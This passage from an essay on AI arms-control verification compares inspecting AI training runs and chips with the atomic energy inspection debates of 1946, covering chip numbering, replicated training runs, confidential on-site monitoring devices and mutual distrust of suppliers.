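Governments could start using the last three fairly soon, though how well these work would depend on how many people knew of a violation and how loyal those people were. The technical methods need more research, and until that is done, cheats could probably evade them. The list falls far short of a working inspectorate, but it is more specific than the report that the UNAEC's scientists adopted in September 1946.

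In some respects AI should be easier to inspect than atomic energy. Factories can number every chip, which nobody can do with ore. Inspectors can repeat part of a training run and compare the results with the developer's records. But centrifuges release particles that inspectors can detect from a distance, and AI leaves no such trace.

The greatest advantage may be confidentiality. An automatic device in a data centre could, in principle, report only whether a training run had stayed within the limit. This would ease the trade-off between transparency and security, because the inspecting government would learn little that helped it attack or copy its rival. But both governments would have to trust the device and the chips it monitored, and Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems. American companies design most of the leading chips, so China would have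 much the same reason for suspicion as Skobeltsyn, who expected an international authority to be American in practice.
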